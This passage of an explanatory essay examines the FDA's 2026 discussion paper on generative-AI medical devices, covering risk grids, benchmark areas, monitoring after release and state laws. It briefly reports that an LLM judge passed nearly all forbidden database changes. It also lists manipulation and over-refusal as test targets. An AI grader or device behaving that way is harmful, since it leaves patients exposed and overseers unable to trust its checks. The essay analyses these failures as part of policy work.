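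A product's place on the grid doesn't depend on how it works. Infermedica's hybrid and Verily's model-only app both advise people with chest pain, so they would share a square, even though a deterministic engine sets the urgency in Infermedica's. This seems right, because wrong advice from either would put the patient in the same danger. Infermedica should find it easier to produce the evidence, though, because it can test its engine and language model separately.

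It is unclear how much evidence either company would need. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not linked regions of the grid to amounts of testing or to its existing device classes. The Chamber fears that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design around them. For example, a company might reword its advice so that it counted as information, without making it any safer.

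### Ten kinds of exam

The FDA reasons that nobody can test a device that accepts any input on every case it might meet, and nobody tests doctors that way either. It suggests benchmarks in ten areas. These are large sets of tests run without patients, and developers would use the ones that suit their device and its risk.

| Area | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Late escalation, too much reassurance, escalating too rarely or too often |
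| Staying within its purpose | Giving in to manipulation, drifting off topic, refusing too much |
| Knowing its limits | False confidence about disputed or outdated facts |
| Clinical knowledge | Errors about guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients |
| Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a cause too early |
| Calculation | Wrong doses or units, accepting implausible values |
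| Communication | Confusing or coercive language, encouraging too much trust |
| Consistency | Different results when a case is repeated, reworded or reordered |
| Performance across groups | Worse results for some accents, dialects or levels of literacy |
| Using tools | Unnoticed errors, irreversible steps without a person's approval |

The consistency tests take the place of repeatability, but they measure the problem without removing it. Suppose a chatbot gives a suicidal user a helpline number in 98% of runs of the same message. It would pass ten runs in a row with probability

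0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Testers would need 149 runs of that message for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A computer can do this with little effort, so testers have little reason to run each case only once. Rewording the cases would probably reveal more than repeating them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found far more under-triage when the cases were in a patient's words and the models could answer freely.

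In the FDA's proposals, tests of escalation replace safe fallback. These tests would penalise a device for sending everybody to the emergency department, so a developer couldn't pass just by making it more cautious. The Chamber also wants errors in both directions to count. A benchmark still shows only how often a device gets the answer right, whereas a button marked "chest pain" can lead to emergency advice every time. Developers can keep the button, because the FDA would test the finished product, not the language model alone, and a company would get credit for a fixed rule that catches what the model misses. Testing the finished product also helps preserve evidence match.

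The FDA suggests repeating the original benchmarks after a modification. A company could agree on some changes in advance, as UpDoc did. HLTH (2026) notes that performance can change when developers alter prompts, guardrails or document retrieval, as well as when they replace the model.

An outside supplier might also change a model without telling the device maker. Innolitics has proposed nightly tests to detect this. They would catch a change that affects the tested cases, but could miss one that affects only, say, conversations in Spanish. The FDA suggests letting model suppliers file confidential information with the agency, including promises to announce updates. Filing would be voluntary, and suppliers have little reason to disclose much.

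None of the listed proposals replaces traceability. A benchmark can show that a device gives bad advice about asthma, but it can't identify a rule to rewrite.

The comparison with doctors also has a weakness. The Chamber reasonably objects to the word "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability, and asks for tests of specific tasks instead. An examiner who sees a doctor respond properly to a suicidal patient can assume the doctor would do the same if the patient's blood tests were normal. But ChatGPT Health stopped showing its suicide-line banner when the same case included normal laboratory results. Exams for software therefore need many more variations than exams for people, including some that would be unnecessary for a doctor.

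Another problem with public benchmarks is that models may have seen the questions in training. Keeping the cases secret, as Ada does with its outside doctors' cases, would help. Independent grading would also help, and the FDA would want all graders, including language models, to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. Minutes of a 2024 FDA meeting record a related concern about leakage between models. Independence isn't enough, however, since the judge in Im's study had no stake in the outcome and still passed nearly all the forbidden database changes. Before using an automated grader, a developer should compare it with human experts on dangerous cases, not just on a typical sample.

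### Observed practice

The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not predict how a device will do with real patients. It lists five ways to confirm performance, in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients. For a triage assistant, they might work like this:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the company runs the assistant on messages that patients sent in the past.
2. In a shadow deployment, the assistant runs alongside a nurse helpline, and the software records its advice without showing it to anyone involved in care.
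3. Trained actors describe symptoms to it.
4. Clinicians judge its advice on real cases, sometimes without knowing where the advice came from.
5. In a prospective study, which may be a randomized trial, patients use it and researchers follow what happens to them.

Not every device would need the last step. Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, considers the methods reasonable and notes that they have been used for other kinds of device.

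The first four methods suit triage better than therapy. The patient in an old therapy transcript was answering someone else, so if a chatbot suggests what to say next, nobody can know how the patient would have responded. A shadow deployment has the same limitation. Actors can hold a conversation with the chatbot, but they can't show whether it relieves depression. A company that says its chatbot treats depression would therefore need a prospective study with a comparison group, while a triage company could learn a good deal from the first four methods. The Chamber asked the FDA for examples of when a shadow deployment would be enough.

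For outputs with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. The choice could decide whether a device passes. Most of the urgent cases that Verily's app missed were ones on which its doctors disagreed, and they counted as errors because Verily treated the most common rating as correct. A median doctor would presumably have missed some of those cases too, so the app could do better when compared with that doctor than with the panel.

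*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Companies normally derive their pass marks from a specification of what the device should do, and the FDA has not discussed how to write a specification for a device whose outputs vary. A therapy script served as its own specification, since testers could compare each reply with the approved text. With a generative chatbot, someone has to define a good reply before testers can count bad ones. Woebot's reviewers ran into this problem when a cheerful remark about drinking broke none of their rules.

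### Less certainty before release

In its most contested proposal, the FDA considers "whether it is appropriate to accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company does more monitoring after release. The company might repeat its benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and look for gradual declines in performance. The FDA also asks whether software could do some of the supervision.

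Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before release covers one version of the model and one group of people, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company that has yet to earn anything. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted, and it continues as the model changes. Innolitics sells regulatory help to such companies and has lobbied for the trade since 2024, but its argument about cost deserves attention. Woebot's founder blamed the closure of her company's app on the expense of meeting FDA requirements. In an earlier consultation, the American Hospital Association also suggested that detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance, as 24x7 reported.

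The drawback is that monitoring finds failures by letting them happen to patients. Suppose clinicians review a random 1% of a chatbot's conversations and recognise every dangerous reply they read. Each conversation with a dangerous reply has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being in the sample, so on average

1/0.01 = 100

such conversations would take place by the time the reviewers saw one. That number is the same whether dangerous replies are common or rare. Rarity only makes the wait longer. Reviewing conversations that a classifier flags would shorten the wait if the classifier was good at finding them. Running simulated patients before release could expose many of the same failures without hurting anybody.

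Monitoring is also a poor way to find out whether a therapy chatbot works. People on the waiting list in Therabot's trial improved too, so a company that tracked only its own users could see a similar improvement and credit its product. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance allowed companies to settle remaining questions about effectiveness with data collected after release, though in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data in practice. That reluctance seems justified for depression. Lenz adds that the new monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

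The trade looks more sensible for devices whose errors show up quickly and do little lasting damage. An app that adjusts insulin in small steps, for example, gets another blood-sugar reading within days. For a therapy chatbot, a better compromise would be to require a controlled trial, then release the chatbot to a limited number of patients under close supervision and widen access as monitoring data accumulate.

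The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026. It received more than 500, and their advice differed sharply, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported that respondents included patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

The earlier consultation, on monitoring AI devices in general, suggests where these groups disagree. Patients wanted stronger reporting after release, and medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, MedTech Dive reported. Device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules instead of adding requirements. If companies can enter the market more easily and also avoid new monitoring duties, patients will take on more risk without getting more monitoring in return.

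### The position at the end of 2026

On 20 November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported in *AI Chatbots and Mental Health* that the FDA had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care. GAO also reported that two companies had advertised an FDA designation that allows accelerated review but doesn't guarantee authorization. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. The advisory committee wanted specialised devices and large trials for these young patients.

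In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported a broader official statement that the FDA had not yet authorized any generative device. This is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's description of the insulin app that the agency cleared in December 2025.

The discussion paper is less formal than draft guidance. The FDA states that it is not proposing a policy change and leaves open whether it has the legal authority for these approaches. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions, accepting the first plans for pre-approved changes as early as 2020, before Congress had authorized them. The first company to get a generative therapy chatbot authorized could therefore do more to settle the standard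 of evidence than all the comments on the paper.

Some states already regulate AI in mental health care. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, even if the chatbot has excellent trial results. It also bars therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients, though they may use it for administrative work. Utah's House Bill 452, also from 2025, permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' data.

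General-purpose chatbots are harder for the FDA to regulate because their makers generally don't market them as treatments. Courts may act on them before the FDA does. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health.
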